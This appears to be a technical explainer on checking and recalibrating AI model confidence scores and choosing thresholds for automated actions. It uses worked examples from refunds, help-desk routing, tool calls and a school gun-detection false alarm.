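The shop cares about outcomes, but judging a single payment by its outcome requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, and some outcomes depend on luck. An auditor can apply the reviewer's standard using the shop's records. A practical compromise is to judge each payment by the reviewer's standard and include the consequences as average costs.

### From a request to a payment

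Suppose the model gives a message a probability of 0.92 of being a refund request, and this number is perfectly calibrated. The shop's audits show that 90% of customers who ask for a refund are eligible, and that the software calculates the right amount for 97% of eligible requests. The payment is right only if all three conditions hold:

P(payment is right) = P(request) × P(eligible, given a request) × P(right amount, given an eligible request)

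= 0.92 × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.80

In 1,000 such messages, the software would make about 197 wrong payments. About 80 would go to people who hadn't asked for a refund, which is the only kind of error reflected in the model's 0.92. Another 92 would go to people who had asked but weren't eligible, and 25 would pay eligible people the wrong amount.

The last two probabilities have to be conditional, so the shop measures each one only on cases that meet the earlier conditions. Perhaps only 70% of all the shop's orders are still eligible for a refund, because many are past the return period. Multiplying by 0.70 instead of 0.90 would give 0.62, which is too low if customers mostly ask for refunds soon after something goes wrong.

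Strictly, the shop should also measure eligibility among messages that get a probability of about 0.92 from the model. If vague complaints often get that probability and often come from customers with weaker claims, the eligible share might be only 0.80. The payment would then be right 71% of the time, even though the model's probability and the shop's overall eligibility rate were both accurate.

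### When errors go together

The error rate for each judgment isn't enough to determine how often all the judgments are correct. Suppose the shop knows only that, across all messages, its system misjudges the request in 8%, eligibility in 10% and the amount in 3%. If these errors are independent, about 80% of messages have no errors. If no message has more than one error, 21% have an error and 79% have none. If the request and amount errors all occur in messages where eligibility is also wrong, 90% have no errors, because the correlated errors affect fewer payments.

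Shared errors do harm when the shop relies on one model to check another. A second model that wrongly accepts 8% of messages that aren't requests would let through about six of the 80, if its errors were independent of the first model's. If both models misread the same ambiguous phrases, the second might accept all 80.

### What a mistake costs

Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop $80 and a review costs $4, and the reviewer always decides correctly. If *q* is the action probability, paying automatically has an expected cost of (1 − q) × $80, while a review always costs $4. Paying automatically is cheaper when

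(1 − q) × 80 < 4, which means q > 1 − 4/80 = 0.95

More generally,

threshold = 1 − (cost of a review / cost of a wrong action)

With an action probability of 0.80, an automatic payment has an expected cost of $15.75, so the shop should spend the $4. Other costs give other thresholds:

| Cost of a wrong action | Cost of a review | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | $4 | 0.95 |
| $800 | $4 | 0.995 |
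| $80 | $8 | 0.90 |
| $20 | $4 | 0.80 |
| $4 | $4 | 0 |

If a wrong refund cost only $20, an automatic payment would have an expected cost of $3.94. A $4 review would not be worth its cost, but the difference is only 6 cents, so the shop could do either.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If 2% of reviews end in an $80 error, a review costs an average of $4 + 0.02 × $80 = $5.60, and the threshold falls to 0.93.

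Better calibration can't solve the shop's problem, because the 0.92 was already perfectly calibrated. Even if the model were certain that a message was a refund request, and right, the action probability would be only 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.87, so no probability the model could return for this question would justify an automatic $80 payment. The shop needs better information about the other two conditions. If looking up the order raised both their probabilities to 0.99, the software could pay automatically whenever the probability of a refund request was above about 0.97.

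### Is this tool call correct?

A developer can also directly estimate the probability that a complete action is correct, without multiplying the probabilities of its steps. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) does this for *tool calls*, commands that a language model writes for other software to execute. A wrong call that looks up Venus Williams's tennis titles instead of Serena's does little harm, but one that deletes everything on a disk when the user wanted to remove one file is disastrous.

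Their threshold formula covers cases where holding back has different values for right and wrong calls:

threshold = B / (A + B)

Here A is the user's gain when the software executes a correct call instead of holding it back, and B is the user's gain when it holds back a wrong call instead of executing it. For the refund, A is the $4 saved on the review. B is $76, because the review costs $4 but prevents an $80 loss. The threshold is 76/(4 + 76), or 0.95, as before.

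In the experiments, a correct call scored 1 point, a wrong call lost points, and making no call scored 0. Penalties of 1/9, 1 and 9 points correspond to thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Three small Llama models wrote the calls for 750 test requests involving 50 software tools. The requests came from a dataset generated with GPT-3.5-turbo.

The simplest confidence estimate was the product of the call's token probabilities. A recalibrated version sorted calls into 25 bins by that product, then replaced each call's product with the share of training calls in the same bin that were correct.

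MICE (model-internal confidence estimation) adds information from inside the model. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the researchers decoded a draft of the call from each one. They expected a call that took shape gradually to be more trustworthy than one that changed drastically in the last few layers, so MICE measures how similar each draft is to the final call. A classifier trained on 1,500 labeled examples combines these similarities with the token probability to estimate whether the call is right.

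These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with calibration error measured by a smoothed version of ECE and the other columns showing average points per request:

| Confidence estimate | Calibration error | Penalty 1/9 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.184 | 0.351 | 0.015 | −0.323 |
| Recalibrated token probability | 0.041 | 0.356 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| MICE (random forest) | 0.040 | 0.356 | 0.100 | 0.024 |

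With the 9-point penalty, relying on the raw token probability scored worse than never making a call. Recalibration raised the score only to zero, as would happen if no call reached the threshold of 0.9. MICE had almost the same calibration error as the recalibrated probability but separated right calls from wrong ones well enough to score above zero.

MICE's gain was small. Several methods scored the same 0.356 at the lowest penalty, which suggests that they executed every call and that about 42% of the calls were right. If so, a perfect estimate would have earned 0.42 points per request at any penalty, while MICE earned 0.024 at the highest. Its advantage over the recalibrated estimates was statistically significant for two of the three Llama models.

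MICE did no better than recalibrated token probabilities for tools missing from its training data. It also needs access to the model's layers, which companies don't provide for closed models.

A call counted as right only if it exactly matched the dataset's reference call. This is a strict version of the reviewer's standard that replaces the reviewer with a synthetic reference. A call that did the same job but was written differently would count as wrong, and a matching call would count as right even if it didn't help the user.

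### Judging confidence by the decisions it supports

The *Behavioral Alignment Score* (BAS; Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) combines results for all thresholds in one number. It is based on a program that uses an answer if the confidence *s* is at least the threshold *t* and otherwise abstains. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t / (1 − t). At a threshold of 0.95, a wrong answer loses 19 times as much as a right answer gains, the same ratio as in the refund example, where B was $76 and A was $4.

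Averaging over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives a simple score for each answer:

- right answer: s
- wrong answer: s + ln(1 − s)

A wrong answer scores −0.19 at a confidence of 0.5, −1.40 at 0.9 and −3.62 at 0.99. If a model states confidence *s* and its true probability of being right is *p*, its expected score is *s* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s*), which is highest when *s* = *p*. The model therefore can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence.

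Wu and colleagues asked 12 language models to answer three sets of questions and write down their confidence in each answer. On a scale where never using an answer scores zero, the models scored between 0.39 and 0.76 on MedQA, a medical multiple-choice test. All 12 scored below zero on SimpleQA's factual questions, so relying on their confidence there was worse on average than never using an answer.

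Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and a medium-sized Mistral model had similarly poor ECE on SimpleQA, at 0.681 and 0.688, and scored nearly the same on a standard measure of ranking. But Llama's BAS was much worse, at −2.97 compared with −1.26, because more of its wrong answers had confidence close to 1. ECE grows only in proportion to the gap between confidence and accuracy, while the BAS penalty for a wrong answer has no limit.

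Recalibration on separate labeled answers reduced Llama's ECE to 0.015 and raised its BAS to 0.024. The model had answered 19.4% of the questions correctly, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.194 would have produced a BAS of about 0.020. The recalibrated confidences were well calibrated, but barely more useful than that constant for choosing which answers to use.

A shop that knows its threshold may need a measure other than BAS. BAS gives a wrong answer at 0.90 confidence a score of −1.40, even though a program with a threshold of 0.95 would have sent that case to a person. Wu and colleagues let developers give more weight to the thresholds that matter to them. BAS also assumes that software applies the threshold, because chat models follow instructions to apply one only loosely.

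*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) applies BAS to whole runs by AI agents instead of single answers. Written confidence and confidence based on repeated sampling both had large negative scores, because they were close to the maximum on failed runs.

### A bag of chips in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police with guns drawn detained four students outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. An Omnilert camera system had flagged one of the students as possibly holding a gun, but the police found a bag of Doritos, not a gun.

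People had checked the image before the police came. Omnilert's monitoring team thought it closely resembled a gun and forwarded it to the school district, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official times. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and two school safety officials and a police department representative had reviewed and canceled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

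CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* also reports that the district's safety department canceled the alert, and quotes a letter from the principal saying she contacted the school's officer. Under the district's procedure, safety staff notify the police only if they validate an alert. Principals get the notifications for their information.

The state's inspector general for education found that the principal had opened the video on her phone and enlarged the image, which could have hidden the cancellation message. She noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the school grounds, according to The Baltimore Banner. Four current and former students sued in November 2026, claiming instead that she overrode the cancellation (WMAR-2 News, *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*).

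The system flagged an object in an image as a gun, but sending armed police was a separate decision. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the district's thousands of alerts had required police. The lawsuit alleges that this alert had a confidence rating of 90%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. No court has ruled on the allegations, and it is unclear what the rating measured. If it measured how closely the object resembled a gun, it could be high even when police were very unlikely to be needed.

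The two possible actions also differ in how much harm they do when the alarm is false. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that missing a real gun is the worst outcome. That is a good reason to show trained staff even doubtful images, since checking a false alarm takes them a minute or two. Sending officers with guns drawn can get somebody killed by mistake, so it requires much stronger evidence.

By 7:17, three reviewers had rejected the alert, so the relevant probability was now the chance of a gun given a rejected alert, rather than given any alert. The refund calculation assumes that the software waits for the reviewer's decision before paying. At Kenwood, the district's reviewers reached the right decision within two minutes, but that didn't stop the principal's call. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts (15 had received this one) and that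 staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of relying on text messages.

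## How should each number be checked against outcomes?

A check compares a number with the event it should predict. For the Stripe ticket, the option probability of 0.840 should predict whether the chosen team is right, and the action probability should predict whether the action solves the problem. The confidence field's 0.596 doesn't predict a specific event, so a test can only show whether answers with higher values are right more often. A developer can run all three tests on the same set of tickets if the records are good enough.

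### Collecting the cases

The first step is to write down the event each number refers to before looking at any results. "The routing was right" is too vague. For an option probability, the event could be that a person who reads the message and the team descriptions picks that team. For the action, it could be that the technical team solves the problem within seven days without passing the ticket on. A ticket about a frozen account can meet the first definition but not the second.

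Next, the developer draws cases at random from real use. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends mixing production data with historical logs and examples written by experts. The mix helps find failures, but only the random production cases can show how often a 0.84 is right, because whoever writes the other examples decides how hard they are.

A random sample may contain few uncertain answers. On every yes/no question about the Texas crash reports, fewer than 3% of the accounts had a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. Rafe and Das therefore sampled from five probability bands and weighted the labels accordingly. Because the weights were unequal, the 2,416 labels carried only as much information as about 1,265 equally weighted ones.

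The people who label the cases should not see the model's answer. Someone who has just read "technical, 0.84" is likely to agree with it, which makes the model look more accurate. Labelers who are judging the message shouldn't see the later result either. In an example from *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a reader who can see the pay in job postings may tend to label high-paying jobs as remote, which would make an analysis of whether remote jobs pay more circular.

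For every case, the developer should log the full distribution, the confidence field, the model version, the wording of the question and its options, and the action the software took. The developer has to save the response when it arrives, because repeating the request later can produce a different one. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of 28 early papers, cites a test in which 4 of Jev's 510 labels changed when the researchers repeated identical requests.

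Small edits to a question's wording can also change the probabilities. Rafe and Das's question about aggression originally picked up police pursuits, so they added that pursuits don't count. In the 13 sampled accounts that mentioned a pursuit, the average probability of yes fell from 0.395 to 0.160. They also recorded the version identifier that the service returned with each call, which would have revealed an unannounced model update. The developer should repeat the test after a change to the wording or the model, because the old results no longer describe the system in use.

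### Three tests on one invented table

The numbers in this table are invented. During a trial, a help desk forwards 800 tickets to the technical team, the model's top choice for every ticket, even when the model gives that team a low probability. Each group contains 200 tickets with identical responses from the model. The outcome labels record which team two people chose after reading only the message and the team descriptions. The last column counts the tickets that the technical team solved within seven days.

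| Group | Option probabilities (technical / billing / sales) | Confidence field | Outcome labels (technical / billing / sales) | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 / 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.73 | 181 / 15 / 4 | 150 |
| B | 0.75 / 0.20 / 0.05 | 0.41 | 147 / 42 / 11 | 118 |
| C | 0.51 / 0.49 / 0.00 | 0.25 | 104 / 96 / 0 | 84 |
| D | 0.64 / 0.18 / 0.18 | 0.21 | 126 / 38 / 36 | 103 |

**Option probabilities.** Multiplying each probability by 200 gives the expected counts. For group A these are 180, 16 and 4, and the labelled counts are 181, 15 and 4. The largest of the twelve gaps is in group B, where "technical" had a probability of 0.75 and was right for 73.5% of the tickets. With 200 tickets, chance alone moves such a share by about 3 percentage points, so the option probabilities pass this check.

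The comparison has to include the options that the model didn't choose, because their probabilities can be wrong even when the top option's probability is calibrated. Probabilities in real responses rarely repeat as exactly as they do in this table, so a developer would normally take one option at a time, group the tickets by the probability stated for that option, and compare each group's average with the share of its tickets for which the option was correct.

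**Confidence field.** From the lowest-confidence group (0.21) to the highest (0.73), the share of right answers is 63%, 52%, 73.5% and 90.5%. It should rise at every step, but it falls from the first group to the second. If those two groups were equally accurate, a gap of 11 points or more would appear in only about one test in 40. The field's AUROC is 0.65, compared with 0.69 for the top probability of the same answers. The field fails this check, so the help desk should sort by top probability. The difference between a confidence of 0.73 and 90.5% right answers doesn't count against the field.

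The field in this table is a rescaled sum of squares, the formula that best fitted Jev's published Stripe example. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026), citing TypeSafe, instead gives Jev's formula as the rescaled top probability. That formula would rank answers in the same order as the top probability, as long as the number of options stays the same, but it would give the Stripe ticket 0.760 instead of 0.596. A developer with logged distributions can find out which formula Jev uses by calculating both and seeing which one reproduces the field.

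In the open-weight model Laya, "confidence" has yet another meaning. According to Brom, it is the entropy measure, and the top probability appears separately as "answer_confidence". Even within Jev, choice and score answers need separate tests. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), drawing on TypeSafe's documentation, reports that in a score answer, probability on a neighboring level lowers the confidence less than the same probability on a distant level.

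A chat model's written confidence is presented as the probability that its answer is right, so it should be tested for calibration as well as ranking. Kim and Kang recommend reporting AUROC alongside ECE, stating the rule for what counts as a right answer, and testing with the prompt that the software will use.

**Action probability.** In group A, the technical team solved 150 of 200 tickets, or 75%. Allowing for chance, the long-run share is probably between 68% and 81%, so a developer who used the 0.90 as the action probability would be clearly wrong. Using the model's number this way also gives wrong action probabilities in the other three groups. According to the labels, 181 of the 200 tickets in group A belonged to the technical team, so 0.90 was a good estimate of that share. But 31 of those 181 tickets remained unsolved, perhaps because of account problems that the messages didn't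 mention.

Some actions consist of many decisions, as when a coding agent chooses one command after another. Tang and Zheng call the accuracy of single steps a weak proxy for the success of the whole run. In one game they describe, a program that chose each move separately never saved resources for a later expansion. For actions like these, the outcome label has to record whether the whole run succeeded.

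### Results that nobody sees

The help desk could fill in the whole table only because it forwarded every ticket. If it now sets a threshold of 0.8 on the top probability, the software forwards group A automatically and a person routes the rest. The person sends many of those tickets to other teams, so nobody learns whether the technical team could have solved them. Nobody checks the routing in group A, so the help desk learns of a mistake only if a customer complains or a team passes the ticket on.

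This is the *selective-labels problem*. Lakkaraju and colleagues described it in 2017 using bail decisions, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the same example. A court wants to predict whether a defendant will miss the trial or commit another crime if released. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, the court can't observe either outcome. D’Amour (2025) makes the general point in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve.

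Medical researchers have called a version of this problem *verification bias* since at least 1983. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if only some patients get the definitive examination, because doctors don't choose those patients at random.

A threshold can also prevent wrong scores from being corrected. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes a loop in which a model gives a good action a low score, the software suppresses the action, and no result appears that could correct the score. Retraining on the accepted cases doesn't solve this, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs an example in which this retraining leads to a model arbitrarily far from the right one.

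The remedy is to audit some cases at random, with a known probability. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which a person reviews every case below the threshold and spot-checks the cases above it at a fixed rate. Each error found then counts as one divided by the probability of auditing that case.

Suppose 10,000 tickets arrive in a month, with 6,000 above the threshold and 4,000 below it. The help desk checks 5% of the first group, which is 300 tickets, and finds 9 wrong answers. It checks all of the second group and finds 1,000. The estimated total is

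9 / 0.05 + 1,000 / 1 = 1,180 errors, or 11.8% of the tickets

Dividing the 1,009 errors found by the 4,300 tickets checked would give 23.5%, about twice the weighted estimate, because most of the checked tickets were difficult ones. More audits of the same kind would not correct this. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that an estimate can stay wrong even with unlimited audits if it ignores how the scores influenced the choice of cases. The weighted estimate is also uncertain because it depends heavily on 9 errors. The true number of errors above the threshold could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 340.

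Reviewing cases below the threshold shows whether the model's answer was right, but not whether acting on it would have worked. To learn that, the software has to act on a few of those cases. The help desk could automatically forward a random 2% of its low-probability tickets with little harm. An online shop could do the same with small refunds if it accepted that some would be paid wrongly.

When a trial would be too dangerous, such as sending armed police to a random sample of rejected gun alerts, expert judgment has to replace the missing result. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) used expert judgment for patients whose treatment made their neurological recovery impossible to observe. It evaluated those cases separately from the ones with known outcomes because experts can only guess what would have happened.

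### Late, disputed and wrong labels

Some results take weeks to arrive. Suppose 4% of automatic refunds eventually prove wrong, but only half of those errors are found within a week. A report on last week's refunds will show an error rate of 2%, and the shop may credit a new model version for the apparent improvement. To avoid this, the shop should give every refund the same follow-up time and record unfinished cases as unknown, not as correct.

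When some cases are disputed, the result needs a lower and an upper bound. Rafe and Das calculated what share of Jev's yeses a person would have to read so that at least 90% of the unread ones were right. The share was 0.8% when they excluded the 49 disputed or unclear cases, and 6.9% when they counted all of them as Jev's mistakes.

Labels can also be wrong without anybody noticing. If the model is right with probability *p* and each label independently has a probability *e* of being wrong, a right/wrong comparison will show agreement in a share of

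p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

of the cases. With *p* = 0.99 and *e* = 0.02, that is 0.970. A developer who takes such labels at face value could never confirm 99% accuracy, however many cases they collected.

If a record's only error is to miss a fraction *f* of the real cases, the observed frequency is (1 − *f*) times the true one. With 40% missing, predictions with a perfectly calibrated probability of 0.90 would appear to be right 54% of the time. The police crash forms have roughly this weakness.

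When there are too many records to read, *Who Is the Regression About?* lets a model label them all while a person reads every record that the model marks as positive or ambiguous, every record that conflicts with another data source, and a random sample of the rest. The share of labels in the random sample that the person overturns provides a correction for the unread records.

### Groups behind a good average

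A good overall result can hide a weak group, as with the pooled technical and billing tickets earlier. Brom found large differences between languages. A threshold set to give Jev 95% accuracy on English text reached that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other language settings.

Results can vary just as much between questions put to the same model. In the crash study, a person had to read 0.8% of the yes answers pooled across all 16 questions, but 72% of those for wrong-way driving and none for six of the other questions. A safety office that planned its staffing from the pooled figure would accept many false reports of wrong-way driving.

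A difference between groups can come from biased labels or chance as well as from the model. If the billing team closes tickets as "solved" more readily than the technical team, routings to billing will look more successful. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* warns that observational data alone cannot separate biased labels from real differences, and that telling them apart usually takes experts in the field. A developer who tests 20 groups at the usual 5% level should also expect about one false alarm by chance, even if the model performs equally well on all of them.

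### How many cases are enough?

If a system is right 99% of the time, the chance that it gets *n* independent cases in a row right is 0.99 to the power *n*. This first falls below 5% at *n* = 299. So 299 cases without an error are enough to claim at least 99% accuracy with 95% confidence, because a system with lower accuracy would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. (Here "95% confidence" describes the reliability of the statistical method and has nothing to do with the model's confidence field.)

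Every error raises the number of cases needed:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% accurate | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% accurate | 299 | 473 | 628 |

To show 99.9% accuracy, the developer needs 2,995 cases without an error. The developer also has to choose the number of cases in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good will let too many bad systems pass.

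The same calculation works in reverse. After *n* cases without an error, the highest error rate still compatible with the result is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the 454 correct high-certainty answers on InjecAgent, this gives 0.66%, which would allow about 6,600 errors in a million decisions. A quick approximation is 3 divided by *n*.

These cases must all be ones that the software would handle automatically. If 40% of tickets pass the threshold, the help desk has to collect about 750 tickets to get 299 that count. The cases must also be independent, so 299 messages about one outage are closer to one case than to 299. And they can't be the cases that the developer used to choose the threshold. In Brom's tests, thresholds chosen simply because they reached the target accuracy on a sample fell short of that target in 147 of 190 evaluations.

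Probabilities in the middle of the scale need a different calculation. A developer needs about 246 answers with stated probabilities around 0.8 to measure an observed frequency near 0.8 to within 5 percentage points at the same 95% confidence. Measuring it to within 2 points takes about 1,540 answers.

### What bins do to ECE

Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a probability of 0.82, and 92 are right. It gives another 100 a probability of 0.88, and 78 are right. In a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the average stated probability is 0.85 and the accuracy is 85%, so the ECE is zero. If the bin is split at 0.85, the stated probability in each half differs from the accuracy by 0.10, so the ECE is 0.10.

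Narrow bins can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated because they hold fewer answers. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers a confidence of 0.8, the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin will average about 0.10, because often the number of correct answers won't be exactly eight. With 1,000 answers, the average gap shrinks to about 0.01. ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so these chance gaps add up instead of canceling.

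The developer can estimate the size of this effect with a simulation. It keeps the model's stated probabilities but randomly marks each answer right or wrong, with the stated probability of being right. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range of ECE values that a perfectly calibrated model would get with the same bins and number of cases. The model's actual ECE is evidence of miscalibration only if it is well above that range.

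Bins are sometimes unnecessary. Jev's yes/no probabilities in the crash study had at most 100 different values, so Rafe and Das calculated the gap separately at each value. The same method suits written confidence, which Merdjanovska and colleagues found clustered on a few values. Values with only a few answers will still show large gaps by chance.

The choice of bins can matter less than other decisions. When Kim and Kang compared written confidence with token probabilities, changing how they calculated expected calibration error (ECE) shifted the difference between the two measures by at most 0.027 on average. This was less than a tenth of the effect of changing the text before the answer.

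### Beating random numbers

A calibration error is hard to interpret without a baseline. In April 2025, the data company Scale tested OpenAI's o3, then a new reasoning model, on a very difficult set of questions called Humanity's Last Exam. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked each model to write a confidence from 0% to 100% with its answer. They measured a variant of ECE that takes the square root of the average squared gap.

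The calibration error was 34% for o3, compared with 83% for the older o1, which looks like great progress. Han and colleagues then kept the answers and replaced every confidence with a random number from 0 to 100:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
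| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |

The three other models did much worse than random numbers, and o3 did not do significantly better than random. Its confidence values were spread almost evenly over the scale, like the random ones. On an exam where every model is usually wrong, lower confidence values reduce the calibration error even if they don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

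The test used only one prompt. Even so, o3's confidence carried some information. On easy school mathematics, where o3 got 96.7% right, its average confidence rose to 84%, which was now too low, and the calibration error was 24%. Asking o3 to explain its confidence cut the error to 9%, although it didn't provide the explanation.

A second useful baseline gives every answer the same probability. In the invented table, the model's top probabilities have an ECE of 0.01 when each group is its own bin. Giving all 800 tickets a probability of 0.70 would have a better ECE of 0.0025, although a constant can't rank the tickets. The Brier score correctly ranks the model first at 0.191, followed by the constant at 0.211 and random numbers at 0.333 on average.

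## How are checked numbers turned into a rule for acting?

If a check shows that answers stated at 0.90 lead to a solved ticket 75% of the time, the software can treat 0.90 as 0.75. *Recalibration* uses labeled cases to fit this kind of correction across the whole scale. The developer then sets a threshold on the corrected numbers. The common methods are temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. They differ in how many labels they need and which errors they can fix.

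### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's raw scores by one number, T, before the softmax. Services like Jev return probabilities instead of raw scores, but raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling has the same effect:

new p(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / [p(1)^(1/T) + p(2)^(1/T) + … + p(n)^(1/T)]

A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. T = 2 means taking the square root of each probability. The Stripe ticket's probabilities of 0.840, 0.159 and 0.001 have square roots of 0.917, 0.399 and 0.032. Dividing these by their sum gives 0.68 for technical, 0.30 for billing and 0.02 for sales.

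To find T, the developer tries many values on labeled cases and keeps the one with the lowest *log loss*. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the new probability of the correct option. The developer therefore needs to know the correct option for every case, not just whether the model's choice was right. Fitting a single parameter takes few labels, and in Islam's test 50 labels gave most of the improvement.

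Temperature never changes which option ranks first, but it changes the computed confidence. By the sum-of-squares formula, the ticket's confidence falls from 0.596 to 0.33. The response still contains 0.596 because the developer's own code makes the correction. With a threshold of 0.5, a program that read the supplied field would forward this ticket, while one that recalculated the confidence would hold it back.

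The developer also has to choose the confidence threshold again on the corrected numbers, because no general rule converts the old threshold into a new one. For example, the distributions (0.600, 0.400, 0) and (0.686, 0.157, 0.157) both have a confidence of 0.28, but at T = 2 the confidence of the first drops to 0.26 and that of the second to 0.07. The first distribution's top probability is lower than the second's before the correction, at 0.600 against 0.686, but higher after it, at 0.55 against 0.51.

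On a yes/no question, temperature scaling can't change a probability of 0.5. For the Texas crash reports, it therefore can't correct a yes stated at 0.50, which was right only about 31% of the time according to the fitted curve.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling adds a second parameter, which can shift the midpoint:

corrected p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *b* × *s*)))

Here *s* is the model's score. If the model returns a probability, *s* is usually the log-odds of that probability, and the formula then gives the same kind of curve that Rafe and Das fitted to the crash reports. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1/T, it is temperature scaling for two options. The labels only need to record whether each answer was right.

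*When 80% Should Mean 80%* still recommends Platt's 1999 method for small calibration sets, but the method can fail on a very small one. If every labeled answer above some score is right and every one below it is wrong, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step, and *b* grows without limit. Platt avoided this by fitting the curve to targets less extreme than 1 and 0. With *r* right answers and *w* wrong ones, the targets are (*r* + 1)/(*r* + 2) and 1/(*w* + 2). For example, 48 right answers and 2 wrong ones give targets of 0.98 and 0.25.

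Two parameters can correct much of the error in a model's scores when that error is mostly one of scale. In *Beyond Ranking* (Lin, 2026), Jev judged how relevant text passages were to search queries. Of the pairs from a 2021 test set that Jev scored above 0.9, human assessors had judged only 66% relevant. A two-parameter correction fitted on 2,257 pairs from the 2019 edition also removed much of the error on the 2021 pairs.

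Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of being right never falls as the score rises. The algorithm sorts the labeled cases by score and calculates the share of right answers at each score. Wherever a share is lower than the one before it, the algorithm pools the two groups, and it repeats this until the shares never fall as the score rises.

The invented help-desk trial from the previous section needs one such step. The groups with confidence values of 0.21, 0.25, 0.41 and 0.73 were right 63%, 52%, 73.5% and 90.5% of the time. Pooling the first two groups gives 230 right answers out of 400, or 57.5%. The corrected values are therefore 0.575 for the first two groups, 0.735 for the third and 0.905 for the fourth. This turns a confidence field that wasn't a probability of anything into an estimate of the chance that the routing is right, though the estimate no longer separates the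 two lowest groups.

Isotonic regression needs more labels because it can take any rising shape. If the 12 highest-scoring cases in a small sample are all right, it gives their scores a probability of exactly 1, and a single later error among such scores makes the log loss infinite. *When 80% Should Mean 80%* mentions the usual fix, clipping such values to just inside 0 and 1. This keeps the loss finite, but 12 cases still can't justify a probability of 0.9999999. With enough labels, the choice of method may hardly matter. In the crash study, Platt scaling and isotonic regression reduced the error by the same factor.

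The meaning of the corrected number depends on the labels used to fit the correction. In the same trial, the technical team solved 42%, 51.5%, 59% and 75% of the tickets with top probabilities of 0.51, 0.64, 0.75 and 0.90, respectively. A correction fitted on these results instead of on the routing labels turns a top probability into an action probability. If the threshold based on the costs is 0.70, the software should forward only the tickets at 0.90. If it compared the raw top probabilities with 0.70, it would also forward the tickets at 0.75, 41% of which the team did not solve.

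### An option at exactly zero

Zero to any positive power is zero, so changing the temperature can't raise the probability of an option that the model put at zero. When that option is the correct one, as in 6.2% of Islam's messages, the log loss is infinite at every temperature, and the developer can't fit the temperature without first replacing the zeros with a small positive number.

A floor also distorts probabilities on long lists. Suppose one of 77 options has a probability of 0.924 and each of the others has the floor value of 0.001. Scaling at T = 2 takes the square root of each probability, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The top option's square root is 0.96, but the other 76 add up to about 2.4, so the top option's probability falls to 0.29.

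Isotonic regression can map zero to a positive number, but it maps every zero to the same number. If 70 of the 77 options had been at zero in each of Islam's 1,232 messages, there would have been about 86,000 zeros, of which about 76 were correct. Each would get a probability of about 0.0009, which doesn't show which of the 70 to pick. That information has to come from another source, such as a question with a shorter list, a different model or a person.

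### The default threshold of 0.50

A developer can also keep the raw scores and tune only the threshold. Husain and Saha (2026) did this in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, using 100 logs from an AI agent that handles apartment leasing. People had labeled each log as passing or as containing a failure, such as a failed booking or a missed handoff to a human. Six decision models then returned a probability of failure for each log: Jev 1.13, Perplexity's Decider 1.1 27B, Liquid's d1 and d1-ultra, Cloudflare's Clef Flash and OpenAI's Decisions API.

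By default, the services flag a log as a failure when its score is 0.50 or above. Husain and Saha illustrate how this can go wrong with a hypothetical model that scores every failure 0.40 and every passing log 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 would separate the two groups perfectly, but the default would miss every failure.

Husain and Saha wanted an alerting system with at least 80% precision and 80% recall. Decider, d1-ultra and OpenAI's service each had a threshold that met both targets, but Jev, d1 and Clef Flash did not. OpenAI's service separated failures from passing logs best. Tuning for the highest F1 helped d1 and Clef Flash more than it helped the three models that met the targets.

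Scores that sort this well can still be badly calibrated, like the 0.40 in the imaginary example. Husain and Saha present calibration as a separate step that can make the scores more useful as confidence estimates.

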